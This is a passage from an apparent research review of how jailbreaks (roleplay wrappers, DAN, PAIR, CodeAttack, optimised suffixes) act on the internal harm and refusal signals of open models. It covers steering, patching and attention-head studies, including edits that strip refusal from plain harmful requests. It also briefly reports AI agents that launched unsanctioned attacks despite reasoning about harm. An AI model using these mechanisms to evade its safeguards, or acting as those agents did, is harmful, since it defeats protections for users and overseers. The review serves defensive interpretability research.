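In Llama's reversed group on AdvBench, the contrast at the request kept 99% of its length and had a cosine of 0.81 with the plain contrast. At the response start, it kept 29% of its length and the cosine was 0.47. So the wrapper both shrinks and rotates the contrast. The shrinkage is more closely tied to the jailbreak's success than the rotation is. The contrast was proportionally shorter in the reversed group in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper that had both groups, while the cosine was lower in only 13.

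Because the retained groups are small, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison using one plain contrast for both groups, computed from separate requests. They also tried excluding wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 retained refusals. The gap between the groups remained every time.

The pattern also appeared outside the original set-up. In Llama-3.1-70B, the red-team wrapper raised harmful compliance on AdvBench only from 2.5% to 34.2%, but the reversed requests still scored 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the response start. Automatically generated roleplay prompts, tested on 50 requests per model, gave scores of 0.88 to 0.94 and 0.05 to 0.09. (Both of these tests averaged over all layers, so the numbers are not directly comparable with the table.)

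### What could produce the gap without a broken relay

Some of the stability at the request is automatic, because the suffix comes after the request and cannot change its activations. The persona and scenario come before the request and could have changed them, but they left about three quarters or more of the harm contrast in place. A wrapper with its rules before the request would be a fuller test.

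In the original runs, the conditions also differed because only the plain prompts included a system message. Its absence from the wrapped prompts could explain some of the change in behaviour and activations. Gemma provides a check because it had no system message in either condition, and its scores follow the same pattern. The later experiments on the parts of the wrapper used the same chat format throughout.

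The score at the response start should also fall even if the model's judgement of harm hasn't changed, because the requests were selected for wrappers that succeeded. In plain prompts, the model refused the harmful requests in these groups and answered most of their harmless partners, so the plain contrast there includes refusal as well as harm. Inside a successful wrapper, the model refuses neither. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that activations at the response start follow behaviour.

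A wrapper could also shrink the contrast between harmful and harmless requests by making the harmful ones look less harmful or the harmless ones look more so. The second possibility deserves attention because all four wrappers are about threats or security. When the red-team scenario and suffix surrounded harmless requests, a judge model classed 31.4% of Llama's replies as harmful help. Chowdhury and colleagues could not determine whether those replies had drifted into harmful material, discussed defence in ambiguous terms or been misjudged. If the replies did drift, the framing changed the task itself, and the "harmless" requests were no longer entirely harmless once wrapped. But the models refused at most 2.2% of wrapped harmless requests in the original runs, so the wrapper did not push the models towards refusing them.

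### Persona, scenario and suffix in eight combinations

Each part of a wrapper can be included or left out independently, which gives eight prompts for each request. The table shows the responses to harmful requests, averaged over Llama, Gemma, Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and all four wrappers. The remaining responses were neither refusals nor substantial harmful help.

| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
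|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

No part of the wrapper raises compliance much on its own. Compliance is 80.2% with the full wrapper, but it would be about 36% if the parts' separate effects added up. The scenario raises compliance by 5.4 percentage points on its own and by 39.4 points when the suffix is already there.

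With Qwen3 included, the interaction between scenario and suffix was +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 points with it, so the two reinforce each other only when the persona is missing. This finding depends heavily on the judge, which marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain. If enough of those labels were wrong in the least favourable way, either interaction could change sign, but the large effects of adding the scenario to the suffix, or the suffix to the scenario, would stay positive.

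The persona, scenario and suffix can interact in their effect on behaviour even if their effects on the activations simply add. Suppose the refusal signal starts at 4, each part lowers it by 1, and the model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 2.5. With one part, the signal is 3 and the model refuses. With any two, it is 2 and the model complies, so adding the third does not change the outcome. The scenario and suffix would then reinforce each other when the persona is absent and overlap when it is present, as in the data.

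The rate of harmful help can also change while the refusal rate stays almost the same. The model refuses 23.6% of the time when the persona is combined with the scenario and 23.7% when the scenario is combined with the suffix, but the second combination produces harmful help 15 points more often. The suffix specifies what the answer should contain, so it probably affects how the model carries out the task as well as whether it refuses.

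### Restoring refusal inside the wrapper

The scores alone cannot show that the weakened contrast matters. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore tried to put the missing part back. Their "repair" adds the difference between the plain and wrapped contrasts to every response-start token of a wrapped harmful prompt, at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(r - \delta),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At the best layer and strength, refusal rose to 100% in Llama for every wrapper on both benchmarks. The best results in Gemma and Qwen2.5 ranged from 71.1% to 100%, depending on the wrapper. Qwen3 was less consistent. On AdvBench, repair raised refusal by 99.2 points for the red-team wrapper and by 0.2 points for the military one.

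The opposite test took plain harmful requests and subtracted their component along the plain contrast. At the best settings, Llama and Qwen2.5 stopped refusing 89% to 97% of the requests they had refused before, and Gemma stopped refusing 56% to 76%. All of these settings used a strength of 2 or more, and any strength above 1 reverses the component instead of just deleting it.

Both tests evaluated the direction on the same requests used to build it and reported the strongest of many settings. They are good evidence that refusal can be controlled at the start of the response, but they overstate how reliably. That control was mostly in the middle layers, around layers 10 to 12 of Llama's 32, while the scores in the table come from the last quarter of the layers. Whether the model will comply may already be determined by then, so the weak contrast in the late layers could be a consequence of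 compliance rather than its cause.

An earlier round of tests in the same project used one set of requests to choose an edit and another to evaluate it. Subtracting the change made by the complete wrapper raised refusal from 0.6% to 78.6%, averaged over three models. When Chowdhury and colleagues moved such edits from the response start to the end of the request, the gain in refusal fell from 75.1 points to 1.8. This fits a decision made at the response start, although a direction fitted at one position may not mean the same thing at another. They also split the edit into a part parallel to the plain harmful-minus-harmless contrast at the response start and a remainder. The parallel part alone produced 38.3 points of a 42.5-point gain, so most of the restored refusal came from the same axis as ordinary refusal.

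### The cost for harmless requests

In the two-number example, this repair at a strength of 1 is the same push of (3, 0) that made the model refuse the harmless request too. The tests applied the repair only to harmful prompts, so they could not show whether it also makes models refuse harmless ones.

A later set of steering tests did check for it. Chowdhury and colleagues moved the response-start activations towards their average in prompts without the scenario, or without the suffix, and applied the same edit to harmful and harmless requests. The prompts contained the scenario and suffix but no persona. The figures are changes in percentage points on AdvBench, averaged over two wrappers and two layers:

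| Model | Scenario edit: harmful compliance | Scenario edit: refusal of harmless requests | Suffix edit: harmful compliance | Suffix edit: refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 | −29.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 | −10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 | −35.0 | +6.9 |

The scenario edit had its worst result in Gemma, which then refused nearly everything. In Llama, the effect differed sharply between adjacent layers, which the average doesn't show. At layer 13, the edit raised refusal of harmless requests by about 66 points. At layer 12, it raised refusal of harmful requests by 29 to 34 points and of harmless ones by about 1. The layer-12 edit resembles the smaller push in the two-number example, which moved only the harmful request past the threshold. It therefore looks possible to restore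 refusal selectively in Llama, but the layer-12 edit left most of the compliance with harmful requests in place.

It is hard to say how much ordinary roleplay a repair would damage, because many unedited replies to wrapped harmless requests were already poor. With the military wrapper, 81.8% of Gemma's unedited replies were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The refusal rate also measures only part of the damage. After the scenario edit at layer 21, Gemma refused every harmless request, yet the share of replies with useful help rose from 9.3% to 43.4%, because a refusal can include safe advice.

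The edits also worked less well on the complete wrapper. When the wrapper included the persona, the scenario edit reduced harmful compliance by only 14.1 points in Llama and had essentially no effect in Qwen3, though it still worked in Gemma (−68.1 points). An edit against the persona changed compliance by less than 4 points in every model but Gemma, even though adding the persona's text to the other two parts had raised compliance by 12.4 points on average. Bosco and Srinivasan's attempt to remove a persona direction failed in much the same way.

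### Attention heads and feed-forward layers in Llama

To find which computations carry the wrapper's influence, Chowdhury and colleagues used patching in Llama-3.1-8B, with AdvBench requests and the red-team wrapper. They ran a request with both scenario and suffix, then replaced the output of chosen components at the response start with their output for the same request without one of the two parts. Everything after the replacement ran normally. The changes below are percentage points on 258 harmful requests:

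| Part whose influence is patched out | Component | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Three attention heads in layer 15 | −56.2 | +62.8 |
| Scenario | All attention in layer 15 | −37.2 | +43.4 |
| Scenario | MLP in layer 13 | −23.3 | +27.9 |
| Suffix | MLP in layer 10 | −33.3 | +39.1 |
| Suffix | Three attention heads in layer 12 | −29.5 | +35.3 |
| Suffix | All attention in layer 12 | −23.6 | +29.1 |

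Three heads in layer 15 have a larger effect than the whole attention layer, so the layer's other heads must partly counteract them. One group of three random heads from the same layer left compliance almost unchanged, and another raised it by 16.3 points. Patching in the opposite direction had weaker effects. Inserting the scenario heads' output into a prompt without the scenario raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, and doing the same with the suffix heads raised it by 1.2.

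Patching out the suffix's influence, which carries the competing instructions, restored refusal in over a third of the requests. This favours Wei and colleagues' explanation of competing objectives over the explanation that the model never learned to connect harm with refusal.

Patching changed refusal of harmless requests by less than 1 point, but this is weak evidence that it avoids the side effects of steering. Each harmless prompt received activations from another version of the same request, which Llama also rarely refused, so there was little refusal for patching to transfer. A defence based on patching would have to identify the suspicious text in every prompt and run the prompt again without it.

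To test whether the scenario heads detect if a prompt asks the model to carry out an activity or analyse it, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote three pairs of prompts that differ in this respect and swapped the heads' outputs. Moving outputs from an "action" prompt, which Llama always refused, to an "analysis" prompt cut harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points. However, swaps between two analysis prompts with different wording also changed compliance, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25.0 in another. The heads respond to something in the instructions, but it doesn't exactly match the distinction between action and analysis.

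The layer-10 MLP and the layer-12 heads both carry the suffix's influence, but a test found no evidence that the MLP acts through the heads. If it did, restoring the heads to their original output should weaken the effect of patching the MLP. On 32 requests, the MLP patch reduced harmful compliance by 40.6 points whether or not the heads were restored. Restoring random heads instead weakened the effect slightly, to 34.4 points. For the scenario heads, restoring a later MLP thought to receive their output weakened the effect exactly as much as restoring a neighbouring control did.

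The components therefore influence refusal, but no one has established what they compute or how they connect. Chowdhury and colleagues also leave open whether the components work through the contrast that the projection score measures, so the "relay" still describes two measurements rather than an identified mechanism. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because 230 of its 258 requests had appeared in earlier analyses that could have guided the choice of layers. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the largest effect, the reduction from the scenario heads, because 145 of the 516 labels would have to change to erase it.

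### Models that name the risk and comply

Other evidence suggests that models can recognise harm and still comply. For one persona jailbreak, Chua and colleagues found that the refusal signal was lower but the harm signal was intact. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) describe roleplay jailbreaks in which models acknowledge a risk in their written reasoning and comply anyway. They connect this to moral disengagement, a term from psychology for the ways people excuse acts that violate their own standards.

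When a model acknowledges a risk in its written reasoning, that is evidence that it can still use its judgement of harm after reading the wrapper. An intact contrast at the request does not establish this. But the framing can also shape the written reasoning, as it can any other output. A model playing a security analyst may mention dangers because analysts do, even if mentioning them has no effect on whether it refuses.

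Even without roleplay, a model can recognise that an action is harmful and still carry it out. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) is named for reasoning in which a model clearly understands that a request is harmful but rationalises fulfilling it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined simulated reruns of a security incident. Depending on the model, 40% to 99% of the runs in which AI agents launched an unsanctioned attack contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

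*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ordinary chat models decide whether to refuse at the boundary between prompt and reply, but reasoning models can decide anywhere in their chain of thought. When Chowdhury and colleagues let Qwen3 reason before answering, it still complied with about 90% of wrapped harmful requests. The contrast was again far weaker at the start of the response than at the request, but they measured it before the reasoning began. The model could still have refused during its reasoning or answer, which together could take up to 1,536 tokens, so the early loss of contrast cannot by itself explain why it complied.

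## Attention heads and circuits that respond to the wrapper

In Llama-3.1-8B, three attention heads carried much of one roleplay scenario's influence on refusal. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for such heads across several kinds of attack. They found that successful jailbreaks lower the refusal signal in some heads and raise it in others, and concluded that the model still represents the harm. This conclusion depends on what the heads with the raised signal respond to.

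### Tracing refusal back to individual heads

Yin and colleagues computed a refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did, at layer 14 of Llama-2-7B and layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They then measured how much each attention head in the layers up to that point contributes to it. A head reads tokens through a value matrix $W_V$ and writes to the residual stream through an output matrix $W_O$. If $o$ is what the head has collected at the response start and $r^{(\ell)}$ is the refusal direction at layer $\ell$, the head's score is

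$$s = \langle W_O\,o,\; r^{(\ell)}\rangle = \langle o,\; W_O^{\top} r^{(\ell)}\rangle.$$

To find the direction one layer earlier that feeds this signal, they run the same matrices backwards and sum over the heads:

$$r^{(\ell-1)} = \sum_h (W_V^{h})^{\top}(W_O^{h})^{\top}\, r^{(\ell)}.$$

Repeating the step down to the first layer gives every head a direction and a score.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out the MLPs and the normalisation between layers. The formula also omits the most direct route, the residual stream, which still carries the output of a head in layer 2 at layer 12 even if no later head uses it. Including that route would add $r^{(\ell)}$ itself to the sum. The scores for the earliest heads therefore cover only influence that passes through a head in every layer in between.

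### Heads that fall and heads that rise under attack

Yin and colleagues compared the scores for ordinary instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and the same requests in successful attacks. The attacks included optimised suffixes, long series of example dialogues and automatic rewrites. Of about 10,000 attack prompts, only 378 for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3-8B turned a refusal into compliance.

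They sorted the heads by how much the scores on two kinds of prompt overlap:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx.$$

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. A head counted as responsive to harm if its scores on ordinary and harmful prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. A responsive head counted as stable if its scores on harmful and attack prompts overlapped by more than 0.5. The other responsive heads are called "suppressed" here if the attack lowered their average score and "persistent" if it raised it.

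| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack pairs | 378 | 176 | 40 |
| Heads examined | 480 | 416 | 1,728 |
| Stable | 43 | 80 | 200 |
| Suppressed | 20 | 21 | 62 |
| Persistent | 19 | 17 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, more than 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, and most of the persistent heads are in layers 5 to 12. The group sizes depend heavily on the cut-off. In Llama-3-8B, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of suppressed heads from 7 to 45, so the groups are better understood as the two ends of a range.

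"Persistent" is also a slightly misleading name, because these heads score higher on the attack than on the plain harmful request rather than holding steady. The heads that do hold steady form the larger stable group, which Yin and colleagues discuss much less.

### Pushing on the heads

To test the suppressed heads, Yin and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests and pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal. Llama-3-8B then complied with 99.5% of the requests and Llama-2-7B with 83.7%, up from almost none. The same push on an equal number of random heads raised compliance to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Pushing eight suppressed heads was enough to reach 95.0% compliance in Llama-3-8B, while the 70B model needed about 40 for a similar effect.

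Lowering the refusal signal in these heads is therefore enough to cause compliance, which is all Yin and colleagues claim. Real attacks may also use other pathways. Yin and colleagues do not report drawing the random heads from the same layers as these heads, so part of the difference in effect could come from intervening early in the network. The intervention may also change the task the model performs. In one published example, Llama-3-8B was asked about evading a screening system and offered a guide to using it instead.

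*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left refusal unchanged, which seems to conflict with this result. But removing a head only deletes its contribution, which other heads may be able to replace, whereas Yin and colleagues added a signal against refusal in several heads at once. It may be possible to override refusal through the suppressed heads even if they are not a small circuit that refusal depends on.

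The evidence about the persistent heads is weaker. Yin and colleagues measured the average absolute refusal activation of heads from the refusal-direction layer up to layer 25. On successful attacks, it was 56% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama-2-7B and 72% in Llama-3-8B. Suppressing the persistent heads lowered it by a further 18% and 14%, respectively. This test had no random-head control and did not measure behaviour. The absolute value also counts pushes against refusal the same as pushes towards it. Without a figure for ordinary prompts, it is unclear how much of the remaining activity is related to harm.

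### Do the persistent heads detect harm or the wrapper?

A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its score can be divided exactly among them. With $A_k$ as the attention paid to token $k$, $v_k$ as that token's value vector and $r_v = W_O^{\top}r$ as the head's refusal direction, the standardised score is

$$z = \sum_k A_k\,\frac{\langle v_k, r_v\rangle - \mu}{\sigma},$$

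where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score on ordinary prompts. Yin and colleagues added up the terms for the harmful request and for the wrapper separately. These are the approximate medians in the two smaller models:

| Source of the contribution | Suppressed heads | Persistent heads |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Within 0.15 of zero | Within 0.15 of zero |
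| Wrapper | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Both groups respond similarly to the request, but the wrapper pushes them in opposite directions. Yin and colleagues infer that the wrapper switches off one group but doesn't erase the harmful meaning, which the other group maintains.

The same numbers also fit a less favourable interpretation, that the persistent heads detect framing rather than harm. Their activity comes almost entirely from the wrapper, not the harmful request. Heads that responded to any text resembling a jailbreak, whatever task it contained, would produce the same pattern. In that case, their continued activity would not show whether the model still recognises the harm.

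The opposite signs are also partly a result of how the heads were sorted. Yin and colleagues grouped them by whether their scores fell or rose from the plain request to the attack, and the wrapper is the main difference between the two. The request's contribution may be small simply because a long wrapper leaves less attention for the request's own tokens.

The shared-wrapper control, which puts harmless requests in the same wrappers, would help distinguish the two readings, because heads that respond to harm should be less active on those prompts. Yin and colleagues did not measure the heads on such prompts in the main experiments or the five appendices. In the appendices, they tested their detector on harmless prompts that models often refuse, but not on harmless requests in the attack wrappers. They also gave one attribution example, a harmful roleplay prompt in which some wrapper tokens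 raised the detector's score.

Chowdhury and colleagues did use this control, so their contrast excludes any effect the wrapper has on both requests. This could explain why they find little remaining contrast at the start of the response, while Yin and colleagues find much remaining activity there. However, the two studies used different attacks and measures.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, ran a similar comparison on attention patterns in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, each in plain and wrapped form, and inserted a short learned marker at a fixed place in the system prompt. A classifier used the attention from the last input token to this marker to assign a harm score from 0 to 1. Without the fixed marker, a wrapper would change where the measurement is taken as well as the text.

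Wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of harmless ones by about 0.03. The gap between the two averages shrank from 0.65 to 0.39, and AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.803. By this measure, some of the harm signal survives wrapping and is not just a reaction to the wrapper.

However, the signal was generally weaker in the 27 wrapped requests that produced harmful answers than in the 73 that did not, with an AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success. Yin and colleagues studied only successful attacks, so the average signal in Luo and colleagues' data may overstate how much remains in such cases. Luo and colleagues also measured different heads, so their results cannot establish what the persistent heads detect.

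### Late heads and the rest of the reply

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) combines probes with an analysis of individual components and follows both through the whole reply. It covers seven attack methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. The framework first appeared as *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

The probes were trained on harmful requests paired with safe versions of the same topic, such as stealing and protecting personal information. From the middle layers onward, they classified new plain requests nearly perfectly. They classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, and some as harmful by the last layers. Because the training data contained only plain requests, some of the "safe" classifications may reflect unfamiliar wording. Two of the three probe types also had directions that corresponded to words such as "Sure" and "Sorry", so they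 may have been detecting how the reply would begin rather than whether the request was harmful.

He and colleagues then scored each head by how much its output directly favours a refusal word over an affirmative one. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 stood out for refusal and one in layer 26 for affirmation. Heads in the same positions stood out in Vicuna-7B, a Llama model with further training. This is evidence that the heads persist through such training, but not that unrelated models have equivalent heads.

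He and colleagues conclude that every type of jailbreak suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the affirmation head. Their figures support the claim about the affirmation head better than the one about the refusal head. In all 35 combinations of attack and model, the affirmation head was more active on jailbreaks than on plain harmful requests, though sometimes only slightly. In eight combinations, the refusal head's activity was within 2% of its level on plain harmful requests, and in two of those it was slightly higher.

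Jailbreaks that shifted these heads more also received safer scores from the probe, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. But the two measures are not independent, because He et al. chose the words for scoring the heads from the probe's direction, and the heads write into the activations that the probe reads. He et al. did not ablate the heads, so the correlation does not show that the heads cause the change in the probe's scores.

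In one attack on Llama-2-7B, the refusal head was strongly active at first and the model began to refuse. The head's activity then subsided, and the model carried out the harmful task. A measurement before the first word of the reply would have missed this change. He and colleagues show the head's activity over one reply for each attack method, which establishes that refusals can fade during a reply but not how often they do.

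### Different heads in the same model

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) more directly tested the competition between refusing and complying. Their attack changes only where one phrase appears in the prompt, so the refused and successful versions contain the same words. They used patching to find heads that affected the first output token, then switched these heads off one at a time. They call a head a safety head if switching it off made the attack succeed more often, and a continuation head if switching it off made the attack succeed less often.

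Amplifying three safety heads in Llama-2-7B reduced the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. These interventions are evidence for the competition that He and colleagues inferred from correlations. Deng and colleagues judged success from only the first 32 tokens of each reply, so they could have missed refusals that faded later in the reply. They also found that safety heads behaved differently in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. ASGuard, a defence against jailbreaks that change a request's tense, also works on individual heads.

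All three studies examined Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, yet they found heads in different places:

| Study | What the method measures | Layers of the main heads |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Contribution to the refusal direction at layer 14 | Mostly 0–3 (suppressed) and 5–12 (persistent) |
| Deng and colleagues | Effect on the first output token | 15–17 and 25–27 |
| He and colleagues | Direct support for a refusal or affirmative word | 21 and 26 |

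The methods explain much of the difference. Yin and colleagues did not look beyond layer 14, and He and colleagues' scoring favours late heads because early heads act mainly through later components. The early and late heads could be successive stages of one process, but none of the three studies traces a signal from an early suppressed head to a late refusal head. The studies agree that a small share of heads strongly influences whether the model refuses, but they differ on which heads.

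The studies also seem to disagree about whether jailbreaks hide the harm. He and colleagues report that many jailbreaks move the activations towards those of safe prompts, while Yin and colleagues report that harm features survive. The choice of attacks may partly explain this difference. He and colleagues' probes still classified prompts from two of the attacks Yin and colleagues used, AutoDAN and PAIR, as harmful in the last layers.

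In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) searched for a whole circuit instead of single heads. They used 100 prompts with optimised suffixes to learn which 5% of the roughly 1.6 million connections between Llama-2-7B's components could reproduce the model's agreement to answer. That 5% is still about 80,000 connections, far more than a person could inspect.

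Mehrbod and colleagues removed this circuit while the model chose its first token, then let the intact model finish the reply. On a general set of jailbreak prompts, the model refused 80% of the time, compared with 30% when they added a random first token. On a set about hacking and theft, the figures were 48% and 28%. However, the model without the circuit produced almost the same output every time, so it may have begun with words of refusal whatever the request was. They did not test ordinary prompts.

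The most important components in the circuit attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at once. Mehrbod and colleagues take this as support for the competing-objectives hypothesis, but components can attend to several parts of a prompt without those parts being in conflict. The amplification results from Deng and colleagues are better evidence for competition.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

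Averages over many prompts can hide different mechanisms. Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, found that groups of features traced from harmful words in a prompt had much less effect when applied to harmless rewrites of it. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore use a method called LOCA to look for the smallest set of changes that would make the model refuse one particular jailbreak.

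LOCA compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused. It uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has a direction $v$ in activation space. One step changes a single token's activation $h$ along a single direction:

$$\tilde h = h - vv^{\top}h + vv^{\top}h_{\text{plain}}.$$

This replaces the token's component along $v$ with that of a token from the plain request. At each step, LOCA estimates which token and feature to change so that the model's prediction for the first output token comes closest to its prediction for the plain request. It makes that change and then recalculates, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

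In Llama-3.1-8B, changes in an early layer restored refusal after six to eight steps on average. In Gemma-3-27B, about nine steps were enough, but only for changes in layer 36 or later. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison usually failed even after 20 steps. The jailbreaks came from a collection that covers 35 attack methods unevenly, because only successful attacks qualified.

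At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly selected changes at tokens in the user's message. By layer 15, it mostly selected changes at punctuation and the chat template tokens after the message. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar pattern. This fits the evidence that models detect harm at the request's tokens and determine refusal where the response starts.

For one jailbreak, which told Llama that it was in a privileged mode, two changes at layer 11 were enough. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, at a template token just before the reply. The other weakened a feature that responds to requests for code, at a punctuation mark in the user's message. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the wrapper both suppressed a signal linked to harm and made the request resemble a harmless coding task.

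At layer 3, the same prompt needed five changes and the explanation was much less clear. One of the features had no recognisable meaning. The last change, which restored refusal, strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted this feature.

LOCA also optimises only the first token of the reply. In 10% of the eligible Llama cases, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word, so matching that word could not show that refusal had returned. On a sample of 50 Llama jailbreaks, a judge model that read the complete replies still ranked LOCA above the two earlier methods.

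LOCA's explanations are less specific to individual words than they appear. When Kumar and Ahuja randomly matched the tokens of the jailbreak message with those of the plain request, LOCA worked about as well. They suggest that most tokens in a refused request carry similar safety information, so almost any of them can supply what the jailbreak lacks. If so, LOCA's changes restore a general signal that the request is harmful, and their success does not show that the model no longer represented the task the user wanted.

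## How different attack types shift the harm and refusal signals

Chowdhury and colleagues found that roleplay wrappers preserve most of the harm contrast at the request but weaken it at the start of the response. Other jailbreaks reword the request, turn it into code or spread it over a conversation. If all these attacks act on the model in the same way, a defence against one should help against the others.

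### Three attacks on a plane of harm against refusal

Chua and colleagues compared successful prompts from three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until the target complies, and CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task. They plotted each prompt's harm signal, measured at the last token of the user's instruction, against its refusal signal, measured at the start of the response. For Llama they used layer 27 of 32, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. Around layer 12 the directions overlap much more, so an attack could hardly lower one signal without lowering the other.

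| Prompt (Llama) | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona (DAN) | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Below zero | High | High |
| Code (CodeAttack) | Low | Low | Weak to moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

The persona result agrees with the roleplay measurements. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model complies even though the refusal signal is active. Chua and colleagues write in their list of contributions that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. In their abstract, they claim only that attacks suppress either the harm direction or the refusal direction. The PAIR result fits only the claim in the abstract.

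If the model complies despite an active refusal signal, the signal may measure something besides refusal. The harm and refusal directions both come from unmatched collections of harmful requests and ordinary chat messages, so they may also reflect wording and topic. PAIR's harm signal also seems to be partly an effect of wording. It is negative in nearly all layers and especially low in layers 0 to 4, where the model has done little processing. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational text. Rewriting harmless requests the same way would show how much of the shift comes from that style.

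The pattern is less clear in Qwen. In the main plot, DAN and PAIR have moderate to high values on both axes, although the paper's discussion of individual layers puts PAIR's harm signal below zero in both models. CodeAttack prompts lie close to harmless ones in Qwen as well.

### The harm signal during the reply

A model that does not register harm in a request may still register it in its own answer. To test this, Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: ordinary answers to harmless prompts, refusals, and harmful answers that they obtained by ablating the refusal direction. Two new directions come from these averages, each scaled to length one:

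$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{reply}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

Replies to DAN and PAIR scored high on both directions, while replies to CodeAttack scored lower but still above replies to harmless prompts. For PAIR, the harm signal stayed low while the model read the prompt and appeared once it was writing the harmful material. The model must still have understood the rewritten request well enough to carry it out.

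Chua and colleagues argue that the refusal signal in the reply comes too late to change how the model responds. That could explain why DAN attacks work, but with PAIR the refusal signal was already active before the first word of the reply.

The two formulas suggest another explanation. The harmful answers enter them with opposite signs, yet the directions have a positive cosine at layer 27 (0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), so refusals must lie even further along the harm direction than the harmful answers do. The harm direction therefore measures something besides how harmful a reply's text is, possibly whether its subject is harmful, since refusals often name the harmful subject too. The overlap also means that a higher harm score raises the refusal score, even if nothing in the model makes refusing more likely. In Qwen, moving an activation one unit along the harm direction also moves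 it 0.69 units along the refusal direction.

Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of prompt at the token where its signal peaked, rather than at a fixed place in the reply. The weak positive refusal signal in the plot for CodeAttack replies in Llama may depend on that choice, because their layer-by-layer results show a negative signal from layer 24 onwards.

### Suffixes, persuasion and templates

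*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* divides jailbreaks into optimised suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. It scores each prompt by which cluster it is closer to, the same method it uses for plain requests. At the start of the response, the jailbreaks were generally closer to accepted requests. At the last token of the instruction, some were still clearly closer to the harmful requests that the models had refused.

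Since these attacks had succeeded, the result at the response start was almost guaranteed. The result at the instruction is more informative, but it holds only for some jailbreaks. The paper's abstract limits the claim to "certain jailbreak methods", but the conference slides omit this limit and describe the models as recognising the jailbroken prompts as harmful.

A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from the harm clusters correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen for harmful text. Persuasion therefore seems to leave the harm signal largely intact in Qwen2, whereas PAIR's rewriting pushed it below zero in Llama. Both attacks can change the request's wording, but PAIR's rewriting may move further from the original request than persuasion does. Some of the difference may also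 come from the models, since the main plot for Qwen2.5 shows a fairly high harm signal under PAIR too.

### Using one jailbreak's vector against another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested for a common mechanism by steering. They started with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type $j$ that worked on a model, they computed the average change it made to the activation at the last token of the instruction:

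$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\big[h(q \text{ with jailbreak } j) - h(q)\big].$$

The same requests appear with and without the jailbreak, so the subtraction removes much of their content and leaves the average effect of the framing. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, vectors from different jailbreak types had an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66. Vectors for happiness and for an unsuccessful switch to Italian were much less similar to them.

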